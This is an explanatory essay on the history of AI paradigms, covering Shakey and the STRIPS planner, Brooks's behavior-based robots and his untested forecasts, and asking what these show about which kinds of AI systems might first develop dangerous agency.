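# What past disputes over AI paradigms teach about forecasting where dangerous agency arises

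## What is being forecast, and the symbolic approach that came first

Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence have disagreed about what a machine needs to act capably on its own. Most of the field's founders thought it needed a good description of the world and a way to reason over that description. In the late 1980s a group of roboticists, of whom Rodney Brooks at MIT became the best known, replied that it needed a body and a physical world to move in, and could do without most of the description. Both camps built machines and made forecasts, though many of the forecasts can only be inferred from what people chose to work on and what they left for later.

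People who worry about AI today mostly rely on the same kind of forecast, that the most serious risks will come from very large models without bodies. Can the record of the older disputes, which have unfolded over decades, show which kind of AI system will first act dangerously on its own?

Past disputes over AI paradigms were partly about the meaning of words, so this report defines two terms. *Agency* means pursuing a goal over many steps by acting on one's surroundings and adjusting to the results. A program that issues a command, reads the error message and issues a different command has some agency, even if it is not conscious, while a program that answers one question and stops has none. *Dangerous agency* is agency able to cause serious harm against the wishes of the people responsible for the system. This excludes a missile that hits its target, because its owners wanted it to, and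 a faulty bridge-design program, because it pursues no goal even if its errors kill people.

A *paradigm* is an approach to AI with its own methods, exemplary systems and standards of success. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences change. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, a polemical 1991 survey of AI, Brooks thought the field fitted this account fairly well. He described long stretches of incremental work within accepted guidelines, followed by a change of assumptions that starts a new subfield. The older work usually continues and sometimes thrives. Brooks added that founders know what they are assuming, but later researchers tend to lose track of it. Disputes between paradigms are hard to judge because one side seldom loses outright and each has its own standards of success.

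### Situated and embodied

Brooks's survey also distinguishes two properties that people still confuse. A system is *situated* if it responds to the actual, changing state of an environment rather than to a fixed description of it. It is *embodied* if it has a physical body whose forces and movements feed back into what it senses. A machine can have either property without the other. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) repeated the 1991 definitions word for word and gave an example of each combination.

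| | Not embodied | Embodied |
|---|---|---|
| **Not situated** | A running program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers | A robot thrown into the air that moves its limbs to cancel its own spin, using only an inertial sensor, until a net catches it |
| **Situated** | A robot face with cameras, microphones and a voice that converses with a person and reacts to how the person talks and moves | A warehouse robot that drives around people and obstacles, and that anyone can steer with a light push on its handle, whatever its load |

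The instructive cases are embodied or situated but not both. The tossed robot has to manage its own mass and momentum, but it senses nothing of the room. The robot face has a physical presence but exchanges no forces with anything, so Brooks classes it as "not really embodied". The categories do not have sharp boundaries. In 1991 he described the machine in Turing's imitation game, which converses with its examiner by teletype, as wholly disembodied but "somewhat situated", because it has to reply to the examiner in reasonable time.

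That concession matters for the question of danger. A system that adjusts to results must be situated to some degree, since it needs surroundings that its actions can affect and that it can observe. The definition of agency does not require a body. Softbots, programs whose sensors and actions are computer commands, can be situated with no hardware beyond a computer. So can language-model agents, in which a large language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as a command, and reads the result. It might still be impossible to build a *capable* agent without first working through the problems that a body raises. Brooks and his opponents disagreed over roughly that empirical claim.

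### Shakey

Brooks's opponents practiced *symbolic AI*, which reasons over explicit, human-readable statements about the world. The preference for it began for practical reasons. In the late 1940s, Alan Turing considered equipping a thinking machine with cameras, microphones and loudspeakers, but decided that games and code-breaking were better starting points because they required little contact with the outside world. According to Brooks, the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name then established search through possible solutions as the field's main tool.

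The best-known attempt to put this kind of reasoning into a robot was Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute (now SRI International) built and ran from 1966 to 1972 with money from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. Shakey was a motorized cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, an optical range-finder and "cat-whisker" touch sensors. It was named for how the camera shook when it moved. A computer elsewhere controlled the cart by radio.

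*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprinted the project's technical reports, including the ground rules of 1966, which are worth reading as forecasts. The team dismissed engineering limbs and hands as irrelevant to its problem. It made no effort to shrink the computer because it expected technology to supply small ones "sooner or later". It planned no extensive research on vision because it judged existing pattern-recognition methods "more than adequate" for the environment it had in mind.

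Brooks called the resulting style of control sense-model-plan-act. A program analyzed the camera's picture and added what it found to a model of the world made up of sentences in formal logic. One sentence recorded that BOX1 was in the room with the clock on the wall, another that a certain doorway was clear. The model was a *representation* in the strict sense, an internal structure that the system uses in place of the thing it stands for. In the later experiments, the model began with 170 statements, which Nilsson's collection calls quite large compared with that of any earlier automatic problem-solver. A planning program called STRIPS then worked from the model alone to produce a list of actions, and lower-level routines carried them out. When a person typed "use BOX2 to block door DPDPCLK from room RCLK", one program translated the command into logic, and STRIPS composed a five-action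 plan that took the robot through two doorways to the box.

### A plan for fetching a box

STRIPS described every action by what must be true before the robot can perform it, which facts it makes false, and which it makes true. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) explained the method in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* with an errand that needs only two kinds of action. The robot is in room R1, a box is in room R2, and door D1 connects the rooms. The goal is to have a box in R1.

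| Action | Preconditions | Deleted facts | Added facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOTHRU (d, r1, r2): go through door d from room r1 into room r2 | The robot is in r1; d connects r1 and r2 | The robot's previous room | The robot is in r2 |
| PUSHTHRU (b, d, r1, r2): push object b through door d from r1 into r2 | The robot and b are both in r1; d connects r1 and r2 | The previous rooms of the robot and of b | The robot and b are in r2 |

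The program works backward from the goal. It tries to prove from the model that a box is in R1, and fails. It then looks for an action whose added facts would let the proof continue, and finds PUSHTHRU with R1 as the destination. The preconditions of PUSHTHRU require the robot to be in the same room as the box. The box is in R2 and the robot is not, so getting the robot into R2 becomes a subgoal. GOTHRU would achieve this, and its preconditions already hold because the robot is in R1 and D1 leads to R2.

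Working forward, the program first applies GOTHRU (D1, R1, R2), which deletes "the robot is in R1" from the model and adds "the robot is in R2". It then applies PUSHTHRU (BOX1, D1, R2, R1), which changes the locations of the robot and the box from R2 to R1. This second step depends on a general statement in the model that a door connecting one room to another also connects them the other way. Without that statement, the model would let the robot enter R2 but not return. The goal is now provable, and the program has a plan, the two actions in order, before the robot moves.

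Because a robot's actions can fail, the SRI team had a supervising program, PLANEX, compare the model with the plan after each action. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) explain in *STRIPS, a retrospective* that PLANEX checked whether the goal was already true, then whether the conditions for the last step held, then those for the step before, and so on back through the plan. It could therefore skip a step that had become unnecessary by chance or repeat one that had failed. In one trial, the robot entered a room and found a box blocking the door to the next. Because the team had stored the plan with variables in place of particular rooms and doors, PLANEX could apply it to other rooms, and it sent the robot around through a fourth room.

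By the definition above, Shakey had agency, though only in a world of boxes and doorways. It pursued goals over several steps and adjusted to what happened. It also complicates the picture of symbolic AI as reasoning without sensory feedback. As Brooks acknowledged, Shakey's low-level routines ran in fairly tight loops with the bump sensors and wheel counters. The planner, however, worked from a description of the world.

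### The hypothesis behind it

In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose Logic Theorist had been one of the first programs to prove theorems by search, published their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. It stated the principle behind work like Shakey. A physical symbol system is a machine that stores structures of symbols and has processes for creating, copying and changing them. Newell and Simon proposed that such a system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". *Sufficient* means that a large enough system of this sort, suitably organized, can be generally intelligent. *Necessary* means that anything generally intelligent, including a person, will turn out on examination to be a physical symbol system.

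Newell and Simon offered this as an empirical hypothesis and attached no date to it, but it implied where researchers should focus. If symbols suffice, capable agency should come from richer models of the world and better planners to search them, while cameras and wheels are peripherals that others can improve. According to Brooks, the early robot builders made a related forecast, at least implicitly, that once a robot could manage in a static environment, they could move on to a changing one.

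The optimists had some evidence that better use of stored symbols could extend what a planner could do. Fikes and colleagues gave STRIPS a series of increasingly long tasks, with and without access to its own earlier plans. It could solve the last task only by using those plans, from which it assembled an eleven-action plan in which the robot crosses three rooms, opens a door on the way, and pushes together two pairs of boxes in a fourth. Another series ended with a nineteen-action plan for collecting three boxes from three rooms.

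### What went badly

Planning was slow, and it got slower as the robot's model of the world grew. In *STRIPS*, Fikes and Nilsson (1971) reported three tasks in a model of about thirty statements. Each took between 66 and 123 seconds of computing time, roughly three quarters or more of it spent proving theorems. One solution had the robot climb onto a box, climb off, push the box to the light switch and climb back on. This was only on paper; the real robot, Shakey, could neither climb nor work a switch. A year later the model had about 160 statements, and plans of four to seven actions took three to fourteen minutes when the planner could not reuse old ones. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but Fikes and Nilsson had already warned against setting problems far beyond the system's known abilities, because the number of possibilities to search would make a solution unlikely.

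Brooks, however, wrote that Shakey and its contemporaries ran "excruciatingly slowly" mainly because of perception and building the world model, while planning and acting took relatively little time. If he was right, a much faster planner would have helped Shakey less than the figures for STRIPS suggest.

The rooms were a more serious matter. In *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), Peter Hart, one of the builders, explains that the team designed them to suit the robot's limited sensors. SRI's own reports call the environment "real, but contrived". The floor tiles had no detectable markings, and a dark strip along the base of the pale walls made the edge of the floor visible to the camera. The objects were boxes and wedges with plain painted faces. The team first used black paint for contrast, then switched to red, which still looked dark to the camera but reflected enough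 light for the range-finder. Hart also recalls that the team planned to borrow existing vision methods but found very little to borrow, so the project had to start its own vision work.

Very little moved in these rooms except the robot. Brooks mentions a "gremlin", a person who would secretly move a block, perhaps once in a run of many hours. Shakey could not perceive the block moving; at most it might notice later that something was out of place. Brooks wrote that none of the early robots built on the sense-model-plan-act pattern ever progressed from static surroundings to busy ones. He added that, by 1991, no mobile robot had matched all of Shakey's abilities in an ordinary office. He meant this last point as a criticism of Shakey's prepared rooms, but it was also true of his own robots.

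Defenders of symbolic AI have a counterexample to the idea that a capable body brings agency. In the article by Kuipers and colleagues, Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the symbolic approach, recalls that a Japanese corporation asked him in 1993 to evaluate a large humanoid robot. It walked without falling and could climb stairs, but it had no goal-directed behavior. This is one man's recollection, given at an event honoring the robot Shakey, but if it is accurate, the humanoid had impressive physical abilities and no agency.

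The deepest difficulty was logical. Suppose a robot walks across a room. A person takes it for granted that the boxes stay where they were, but a theorem prover can take nothing for granted. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, an early technical note on the program, showed what this meant for a previous planner by their colleague Cordell Green, which did all its work by formal proof. That planner needed an axiom that, in simplified notation, runs:

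Object(b) ∧ At(b, p, s) → At(b, p, Go(q, r, s))

This means that if an object *b* is at place *p* in situation *s*, then *b* is still at *p* after the robot goes from *q* to *r*. The designer had to write an axiom like this for each kind of fact that an action leaves unchanged. With ten kinds of action and twenty kinds of fact, that could come to nearly two hundred axioms. After every hypothetical step, the program might also have to prove again that a box had not moved. The *frame problem* is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing everything.

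STRIPS got around it with the convention that an action changes only the facts on its lists of deletions and additions. In the errand above, GOTHRU's lists cover only the robot's room, so the box and the doors keep their places without further statements. The convention is useful and takes little work, but the model goes wrong when the lists leave out an effect. If the robot knocks a second box aside while pushing the first, the model still has the second box in its old position. Some facts also depend on others. Two boxes are next to each other only while both stay put, for example, so the designers had to record which basic facts each derived fact depended on. Looking back in 1993, Fikes and Nilsson called their own solution "vague and flawed". They noted that STRIPS allowed one action at a time, treated actions as instantaneous, and assumed that nothing changed except through the plan.

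The researchers already knew this. In the abstract of *Some new directions in robot problem solving* (1972), from the project's last year, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson described their plans as "simple", meaning that they involved a single robot with a single goal in a static environment, and proposed ways to relax each restriction. The later disagreement was over whether relaxing these restrictions one by one would ever produce a robot that could cope with an ordinary room, or whether the central model had been a mistake from the start.

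### How to score a forecast

A forecast about AI can end in four ways, and the 1966 ground rules illustrate some of them. The team was *right* that small, powerful computers would arrive, and *wrong* that the vision methods it counted on would be available.

A forecast can be *right but mistimed*, when the predicted event happens much earlier or later than the forecaster expected. Brooks, who has graded his own dated predictions every year since 2018, splits this outcome into "too pessimistic" and "too optimistic". A large timing error is serious in a forecast of danger, because the date determines who has to prepare and how soon. Undated forecasts, such as the SRI team's "sooner or later", can't be judged mistimed. Anyone who still expects planners over symbolic models to produce capable agents can likewise always say it will take longer.

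A forecast can also be *undecidable because the terms shifted*. Brooks has a partial equivalent, "hemming and hawing", which he uses when a predicted technology appears to have arrived but undisclosed people behind the scenes are doing some of the work. The meaning of a word can shift too. Newell and Simon's claim that symbols are necessary would fail if someone built a generally intelligent machine without them. But if their defenders may count any internal state of any machine as a symbol, no such machine can exist, and the claim no longer predicts anything.

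## Brooks's insect-like robots, 1985–1991

When Brooks began building mobile robots at MIT in late 1984, a robot that sensed, modeled and planned before acting could take one to five minutes, or longer, per cycle. A person could cross the room and leave before the plan was ready. Brooks blamed the way researchers divided up the control program.

Other people had similar doubts at about the same time. *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks's 1991 survey, describes two other groups alongside his own. Rosenschein and Kaelbling at SRI programmed a robot called Flakey, which drove around ordinary offices near Shakey's old rooms. Agre and Chapman at MIT wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game by keeping track of things like the nearest opponent, whichever one that was. Pengi was one of the founding systems of a movement known for its robots, and Brooks included it even though it existed only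 in software.

### Layers instead of stages

Brooks called his alternative the *subsumption architecture*. He first described it in a 1985 laboratory memo, *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, which showed it controlling a detailed simulation. The journal article of the same title, Brooks (1986), added a physical robot, later known as Allen.

In the sense-model-plan-act design, each stage depended on the one before, so the robot could do nothing until someone had built them all. Brooks divided the problem by task instead. Each layer of his program connects sensors to motors and produces one kind of behavior, by itself or with help from the layers below it. The designer builds and debugs the lowest layer, never changes it again, and adds the next one on top. Brooks listed eight levels of competence that a robot might reach this way.

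| Level | Competence | State in 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Avoid contact with objects, moving or still | Working |
| 1 | Wander without hitting things | Working |
| 2 | Head for distant places that look reachable | Partly working, with sonar standing in for unfinished stereo vision |
| 3 | Build a map and plan routes | Not built |
| 4 | Notice changes in the "static" environment | Not built |
| 5 | Reason about identifiable objects and do tasks with them | Not built |
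| 6 | Make and carry out plans that change the world | Not built |
| 7 | Reason about how objects behave and modify plans accordingly | Not built |

The list is also a research forecast. Shakey had already done much of levels 5 and 6 in rooms prepared for it. Brooks proposed to reach those levels by building the lower ones first, and to do so in unprepared rooms.

Each layer is a network of small *finite state machines*, modules that are always in one of a few named states and move to another when a message arrives or a timer runs out. None of the modules Brooks had written by 1986 needed more than sixteen states. The modules share no memory and send one another short messages over fixed wires. They do not acknowledge what they receive, and a new message overwrites an unread one, so many messages get lost. This does limited harm because modules keep sending and usually only the latest reading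 matters.

A higher layer can interfere with a lower one in two ways. In *inhibition*, a wire from the higher layer attaches to a module's output, and a signal on the wire briefly blocks anything the module sends. In *suppression*, the wire attaches to a module's input, and a signal on it replaces the usual message. The module then processes the replacement as it would the original.

In the first version, the designer set how long each interruption lasted. Later robots used a fixed period of two clock ticks (0.08 seconds on most robots), so a higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If the higher layer failed or fell behind, the lower layer's messages got through again and the robot went back to simpler behavior.

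### What Allen did when someone got in the way

Allen was a cylinder about 17 inches across and 30 inches high, with three drive wheels and a ring of twelve sonar sensors. Most of its computing ran on a separate machine connected by radio.

In the lowest layer, a module called Sonar turns the readings into a small map of the obstacles around the robot. Feelforce then treats every obstacle as something that pushes the robot away, with a strength that falls off as the square of the distance:

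**F** = −Σ **u**ᵢ / dᵢ²

Here dᵢ is the distance to obstacle *i* and **u**ᵢ is the direction toward it, so an obstacle one meter away pushes four times as hard as one at two meters. If the total is large enough, Runaway sends a new heading to Turn, which rotates the robot on the spot and then triggers Forward to drive it. Another module, Collide, sends a halt signal to Forward whenever something is straight ahead. With this layer alone, Allen moved to an open space and stayed there until someone approached. Two people could herd it through a doorway or between rows of disk drives.

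The next layer adds wandering. Its Wander module produces a new heading about every ten seconds. The Avoid module treats that heading as a pull, adds it to the pushes from Feelforce, and sends the combined result to Turn, where it suppresses the message from Runaway. Feelforce and Collide continue to work as before.

The third layer gives the robot a destination. When Allen has been idle for a few seconds, Whenlook stops the wandering and starts a search for a long corridor of free space. Pathplan receives the angle and distance of the corridor's far end and sends Avoid headings that suppress the random ones. Another module, Integrate, adds up the robot's actual movements, as measured at its wheels.

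Suppose that Allen is on its way across the room and a person steps in front of it:

1. The sonar readings change, and Feelforce's total now includes a strong push back from the person.
2. Collide halts the robot. Forward reports how far the wheels have carried it, and the report makes Turn ready for a new command.
3. Avoid adds the push to Pathplan's heading, and the sum points off to one side.
4. Allen turns and drives that way. The total from Integrate shows that it has left the direct line, so Pathplan's next heading points to the goal from the new position.
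5. As the robot passes the person, the push fades and Pathplan's heading reaches Turn almost unchanged.

No module identifies the obstacle as a person or records that the robot has made a detour. Brooks reports that Allen got around people this way and still reached its original goal, even when it had to squeeze between closely spaced obstacles.

The same arithmetic could trap Allen. A bad sonar reading sometimes placed the goal behind a wall, and Allen would drive forward until the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly canceled. It would then stand still, because Avoid does not send a heading for a trivial movement. After a few seconds, Whenlook detected that the robot was idle and started a new search. A timer thus freed the robot even though nothing in the program had diagnosed the mistake. Allen had some agency, since it pursued a goal over several moves and corrected for the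 results, although the goal was only a direction and a distance.

The evidence for this is thin. The robot Allen ran for a few hours in a laboratory and a machine room. It hit nothing, but Brooks noted that the moving obstacles had "been careful to move slowly". It counted wheel turns to estimate when it had arrived, and could not detect when a wheel slipped.

The 1986 article is also less radical than Brooks's reputation suggests. Sonar's output is a representation in the strict sense, even if it lasts only a moment. Two of the nine "dogmatic principles" he set out at the start are that map making is crucial for a useful robot and that a robot living among people must model the world in three dimensions.

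### Soda cans and six legs

*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes the robots that followed, which tested how much behavior very little machinery could produce. Tom and Jerry, two toy cars, wandered, avoided obstacles and chased moving objects using three layers on a single chip of 256 logic gates. Squirt, which weighed about 50 grams, used 1,300 bytes of code to hide in dark corners and, a few minutes after a noise, move toward where the noise had come from.

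Jon Connell, a member of Brooks's laboratory, programmed a more ambitious robot, Herbert, to wander through offices, take empty soda cans from desks and bring them back to where it had started. Herbert had 24 slow processors, 30 infrared sensors for detecting nearby obstacles, a laser scanner for finding can-shaped objects, and an arm with its own sensors. Fifteen separate behaviors controlled the arm. The modules that produced behavior sent one another no messages, and none kept information for longer than three seconds.

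Herbert's parts coordinated through their effects on the world. When the laser system found a can, it only drove the robot until the arm faced the can. The arm's modules monitored the wheels, and when the wheels stopped turning, the arm began to search. When an object between the fingers broke an infrared beam, the hand closed. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and the hand would close and the arm would pull back as if the robot had found the can itself.

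Getting home was harder because Herbert's memory lasted only three seconds. Connell gave it navigation rules of the form "when passing through a door southbound, turn left". Herbert used one set of rules when its fingers were apart and another when they were closed around a can, so the position of its fingers recorded whether it had a can, the only fact it needed to remember.

According to Brooks's *Intelligence Without Reason*, Herbert found cans in some tens of trials, picked them up more than a hundred times, and navigated for many hours. It completed the whole errand, from setting out to returning with a can, only once, in "one finale". Part of the trouble was simply that its chips worked loose in their sockets after 15 minutes or less on average. Still, although there is good evidence that each part of this line of work's most striking demonstration worked, the evidence for the whole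 is a single run.

Genghis, a six-legged robot 35 centimeters long and weighing about a kilogram, is the clearest example of how coordinated movement can arise without a coordinator. *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) describes how Brooks built its controller in eight additions, reaching a total of 57 state machines, without altering anything already in place. Each leg has one motor that swings it forward and back and another that lifts it.

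Genghis's walk results from a few reflexes. Whenever a leg is up, one module swings it forward. A single module for the whole robot adds up the forward and backward positions of all six legs and acts to keep the sum at zero, so when one leg swings forward, the legs on the ground all move back a little and push the body ahead. Another reflex puts the raised leg down. One more module sends timed signals to lift the legs in a sensible order. If it lifts three legs together every 1.2 seconds, Genghis walks like an insect, on alternating tripods. In this basic version, 30 of the 32 machines deal with one leg each and only two coordinate the whole robot. No part of the program specifies a path for the body.

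Without feedback, Genghis pitched and rolled badly on uneven ground. To measure how much later additions helped, Brooks had it walk for 12 seconds over a flat surface with one obstacle 5 centimeters high. A module that eased off a leg when the force on it rose too high cut the variation in pitch by about a third, and adding modules that responded to steep pitch brought the total reduction to nearly half. The first module also cut the variation in roll by a little more than a quarter, but the pitch modules left it unchanged. Such measurements were rare in the field, though these cover only one obstacle and one short test. With infrared sensors and three more modules, Genghis could also follow a person who walked slowly.

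In a later experiment, Pattie Maes and Brooks had a six-legged robot learn to coordinate its legs, using a switch on its belly to signal each fall. The robot flailed at first, but after about twenty trials per leg, over a minute or two, it learned the tripod walk. The designers had supplied the behaviors, and the robot learned only when to use each one.

### Toto's map

Herbert and Genghis responded to what was in front of them. That isn't enough for a robot that must go to a place it can't currently sense, and critics expected the approach to fail there. The laboratory addressed this problem with Maja Mataric's robot Toto. Mataric's *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* describes how Toto used sonar and a compass to learn its way around an office.

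Toto's lowest layer makes the robot follow walls and the edges of furniture. A second layer detects landmarks from the way the robot moves, such as a long straight stretch beside a wall. The map layer begins as a stock of identical, unused clusters of state machines. When Toto finds a new landmark, an unused cluster assigns itself to that place and links to the clusters for neighboring places. The clusters also compare their predictions with what the robot is detecting. The cluster that fits best becomes the most active, which indicates where the robot is.

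To send Toto somewhere, a person presses a button that activates the cluster for the destination. The activation spreads from neighbor to neighbor, adding up an estimate of the distance, until it reaches the cluster for the robot's present position and supplies the direction that begins the shortest route. As Toto moves, each new cluster it reaches already has the next direction. If Toto strays or gets lost, the activation still supplies a direction once the robot has found its place again. If someone activates two destinations, Toto goes to the nearer one. No part of the robot holds a complete route, and the time needed to find the way grows only in proportion to the size of the map.

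*Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots* reports that Toto went through more than 40 trials over two months in a cluttered office. This was a more thorough test than Herbert's single complete errand, though Toto's task was easier.

Toto plainly had a representation, because its clusters stood for places and the robot used them to get to places it could not sense. It lacked a central store that other programs could read and rearrange, as STRIPS could with Shakey's list of statements. Brooks accepted that Toto had a representation. He complained in 1991 that critics accused him of rejecting all representation, when he had rejected only the traditional kind and explicit internal statements of goals. He then listed what Toto showed such systems could have, including expectations, plans and goals.

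Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, concludes that Brooks's systems contain about as much representation as traditional ones and that his real target was central control. Toto fits that reading well. On that reading, the dispute was over where a robot should keep its map rather than whether it should have one, which makes it less dramatic than the titles of Brooks's papers suggest.

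### Four arguments that traveled together

Gat (1998) recalled in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that subsumption set off a "firestorm of interest" in autonomous robots. The papers that spread it combined several arguments, each of which can succeed or fail independently.

Brooks's best-known argument is that the world is its own best model. He wrote that it is always up to date and contains every detail, and that the trick is to sense it "appropriately and often enough". Herbert supports this best, because its arm did not rely on predicting where a can would be and so could not be wrong when the can moved. But the argument only covers what a robot can sense when it needs to. Allen could not sense what was beyond a wall, so it could not use the world as its model when its goal was on the other side.

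Brooks's second argument was against central representation. In *Intelligence without Representation*, finished in 1987 but not published in a journal until 1991, he called representation "the wrong unit of abstraction" for the bulkiest parts of an intelligent system. A later review, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes his example of an AI program that might describe a chair with only two statements, that a person can sit on it and that a person can stand on it. Brooks argued that the hard part is looking at a cluttered room and arriving at those statements. The researcher does this before the program starts, leaving it little to do but search.

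Brooks cited a study of brain damage in support. In the study, by McCarthy and Warrington, a patient known as TOB could talk sensibly about dolphins when he saw a picture of one, including their use by the US Navy, but when someone asked him in words what a dolphin was, he thought it was a fish or a bird. This is hard to reconcile with a single store of facts that every part of the mind consults, so it is evidence that intelligence does not require one. It does not show that a machine with such a store must fail. Brooks was careful on this point, writing that the way human brains are organized is sufficient for intelligence but that nobody knew whether it was necessary.

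*Elephants Don't Play Chess* added the *physical grounding hypothesis*, that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world. It must get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action. Brooks concluded that "typed input and output are no longer of interest." The hypothesis is much stronger than the previous two claims, because a program that only read and wrote text could still use the world as its own model and do without a central store, as long as something responded to its output.

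The last argument, that intelligence needs a body, has two parts, which Brooks presented together in 1991. The first, about method, is that a researcher who works with a physical robot can't assume away bad sensors or slipping wheels, so only a system with a body has been shown to deal with the real world. This is hard to fault as advice to roboticists, though Brooks admitted in a footnote that researchers can also cheat by simplifying the room. The second part is about meaning. Symbols defined by other symbols lead to an endless regress, and he held that only physical contact with the world ends it. He wrote that for an agent that does not continually take part in the world and perceive it, nothing has meaning and "everything is random symbols".

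This requires participation and perception, but a further argument is needed to show that it requires a body. Brooks's own examples show this gap. *New Approaches to Robotics* describes an airline reservation system as situated but not embodied, because it handles thousands of requests per second and its responses change with its database, yet it deals with the world only through messages. A spray-painting robot that repeats a fixed series of movements is embodied but not situated. If symbols get their meaning from contact with something that responds, the reservation system seems more likely than the robot to have meaningful symbols, and Brooks did not explain why messages would be the wrong kind of contact.

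### Does evolutionary time measure difficulty?

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks used the history of life to argue about the order in which abilities should become possible. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish 550 million, mammals 250 million and humans, in roughly their present form, 2.5 million. Agriculture is 19,000 years old by his count, and writing less than 5,000. Because sensing and moving took most of that time to evolve, he inferred that they are the hard part, and that reasoning, language and expert knowledge are "all rather simple" once a creature can move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce.

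Brooks's own dates do not quite support this. By his figures, about 84 percent of the history of life had passed before the first fish. Unless swimming microbes count as the relevant kind of sensing and moving, evolution spent most of its time on cells and plants, and nobody proposes that AI researchers start there. The argument still holds on a fairer count that begins with the fish, since the time from the first fish to the first humans was about 220 times as long as the time since.

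A more serious problem is that the time a trait took to evolve measures its difficulty only if evolution was working toward it throughout, and evolution does not work toward language or chess. A trait may appear late because it is hard to produce, because it was of no use to earlier animals, or because something else had to come first. A trait that is easy for an engineer to build may never evolve. Evolution has not produced an animal on wheels, for example, although Brooks's robot Allen had three. Brooks himself wrote in 1991 that evolution used generate-and-test, in "stark contrast" to how people must build intelligent systems, and he warned against copying its results too closely. His laboratory had also tried and failed to produce new behaviors by simulated evolution.

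Brooks himself raised the objection that evolution may have sped up because it had hit upon symbols, in which case AI researchers could skip the earlier stages and start there. He replied that robots built on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. That may have been true of robots wandering around a laboratory in 1990, but once his argument depends on evidence from robots, the evolutionary dates add nothing to it.

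The history of AI supports Brooks's ranking of difficulty better than the history of life does. Newell and Simon had a program proving theorems in the 1950s, while the SRI team expected to borrow its vision methods and found hardly any. Sensing was much harder than it looked, and some kinds of reasoning were much easier. But the theorem prover worked without sensing or moving, so if it shows that reasoning is easy, it also shows that at least some reasoning can be built without first building a body. Brooks could answer that everyday reasoning, unlike proving theorems, does depend on a body. That is a reasonable position, but the fossil record can't settle it, because the order in which abilities developed in animals shows only one route that works. An engineer may find another, particularly by drawing on what people have already said and written, which evolution could not do.

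### How much Brooks took back

*Elephants Don't Play Chess* takes its title from Brooks's reply to people who pointed to things his robots could not do. He wrote that it is unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it does not play chess, and that nobody complains that a medical expert system can't climb mountains. He conceded that his side did claim it would eventually solve the whole problem, but argued that it should be allowed to work step by step, as symbolic researchers had been. Both camps, he said, could offer "only vague hopes" that their results would generalize. Traditional AI did sophisticated reasoning in impoverished settings and hoped to make it robust. His group's robots did simple things robustly in messy settings, and the group hoped to build up to more sophisticated behavior.

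Brooks acknowledged that his group did not know how to get more than about a dozen behavior modules to cooperate, how to combine information from several senses when a task required it, or how to automate the design of new modules. He wrote that nobody could say the approach would scale to arbitrarily complex systems, and that the same was true of symbolic AI.

Brooks's tone varied with the audience. *New Approaches to Robotics* reports that the community is divided, that evaluation is difficult, and that some researchers are putting a traditional planner on top of a reactive system. It says "others" argue that purely behavior-based systems are all that anyone needs, and the paper it cites for this is his own *Intelligence Without Reason*, from the same year. In that paper he dismissed the suggestion that he was exaggerating for effect and privately favored a hybrid. "That is not what I believe",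 he wrote. He thought the new approach could be extended to "cover the whole story", including human intelligence.

It would therefore be wrong to judge Brooks only on the mild version of his claims. The table below states his main forecasts in the form he was willing to defend, each with an outcome that would count against it.

| Forecast | Where Brooks made it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
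| The behavior-based approach will extend to all of intelligence and prove dominant | *Intelligence Without Reason* | Another approach produces the most capable systems |
| Thought will emerge as robots deal with more complex surroundings, without anyone programming it in | *Intelligence Without Reason* | Robots cope with complex surroundings and still do no reasoning beyond what their designers built in |
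| A symbolic planner on top of a reactive layer brings only a small gain and postpones the planner's limits | *Intelligence Without Reason* | Such hybrids become standard and keep improving |
| Language, problem-solving and expert knowledge are simple once sensing and moving work | *Elephants Don't Play Chess* | Robots move and sense as well as animals, and language and reasoning are still hard to add |
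| A system without physical grounding will not become intelligent | *Elephants Don't Play Chess* | A system whose input and output are text becomes broadly capable |
| Physically grounded robots will leave the laboratory and radically change the world | *Elephants Don't Play Chess* | They remain demonstrations, or sell in numbers but change little |
| Traditional symbolic systems will never transfer to the real settings that behavior-based robots already inhabit | *New Approaches to Robotics* | A planner with a central model runs a robot in ordinary, busy surroundings |

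Brooks also expected consciousness to emerge along with thought, but that forecast can't be checked because he offered no test for consciousness. He gave no dates for any of his forecasts. He speculated about products, including a colony of tiny robots that would stay on a television screen, draw power from its electron beam and clean the glass.

These papers do not discuss dangerous machines, but the order of development they predict would matter a great deal to anyone worried about such machines. If reasoning comes easily, but only after a machine can sense and move as well as an animal, then the first broadly capable agents will be robots, and they will arrive after a long and visible series of less capable ones. Anyone who accepted this in 1991 and wanted early warning would have watched robotics laboratories and paid little attention to programs that only read and wrote text.

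## Cog: from robot insects to a humanoid

In 1993, Brooks and his students at MIT began building Cog, a humanoid robot that was the most direct test of his forecast that the methods behind the robot insects would extend to human intelligence. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh had already explained why he expected them not to extend that far. Kirsh submitted his paper, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991), in 1987, and it appeared in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* as Brooks's *Intelligence without Representation*.

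### What Kirsh thought the insects lacked

Kirsh preferred to argue about concepts rather than representations, because on a loose definition Brooks's robots already had representations. For Kirsh, having a *concept* means being able to pick out something that stays the same across many situations and combine it with other such things, even in thoughts about what is not the case. Someone with the concept of red understands that apples and paint can both be red, even when neither is in sight. Kirsh added that a machine might have this ability without containing anything an engineer could identify as a symbol.

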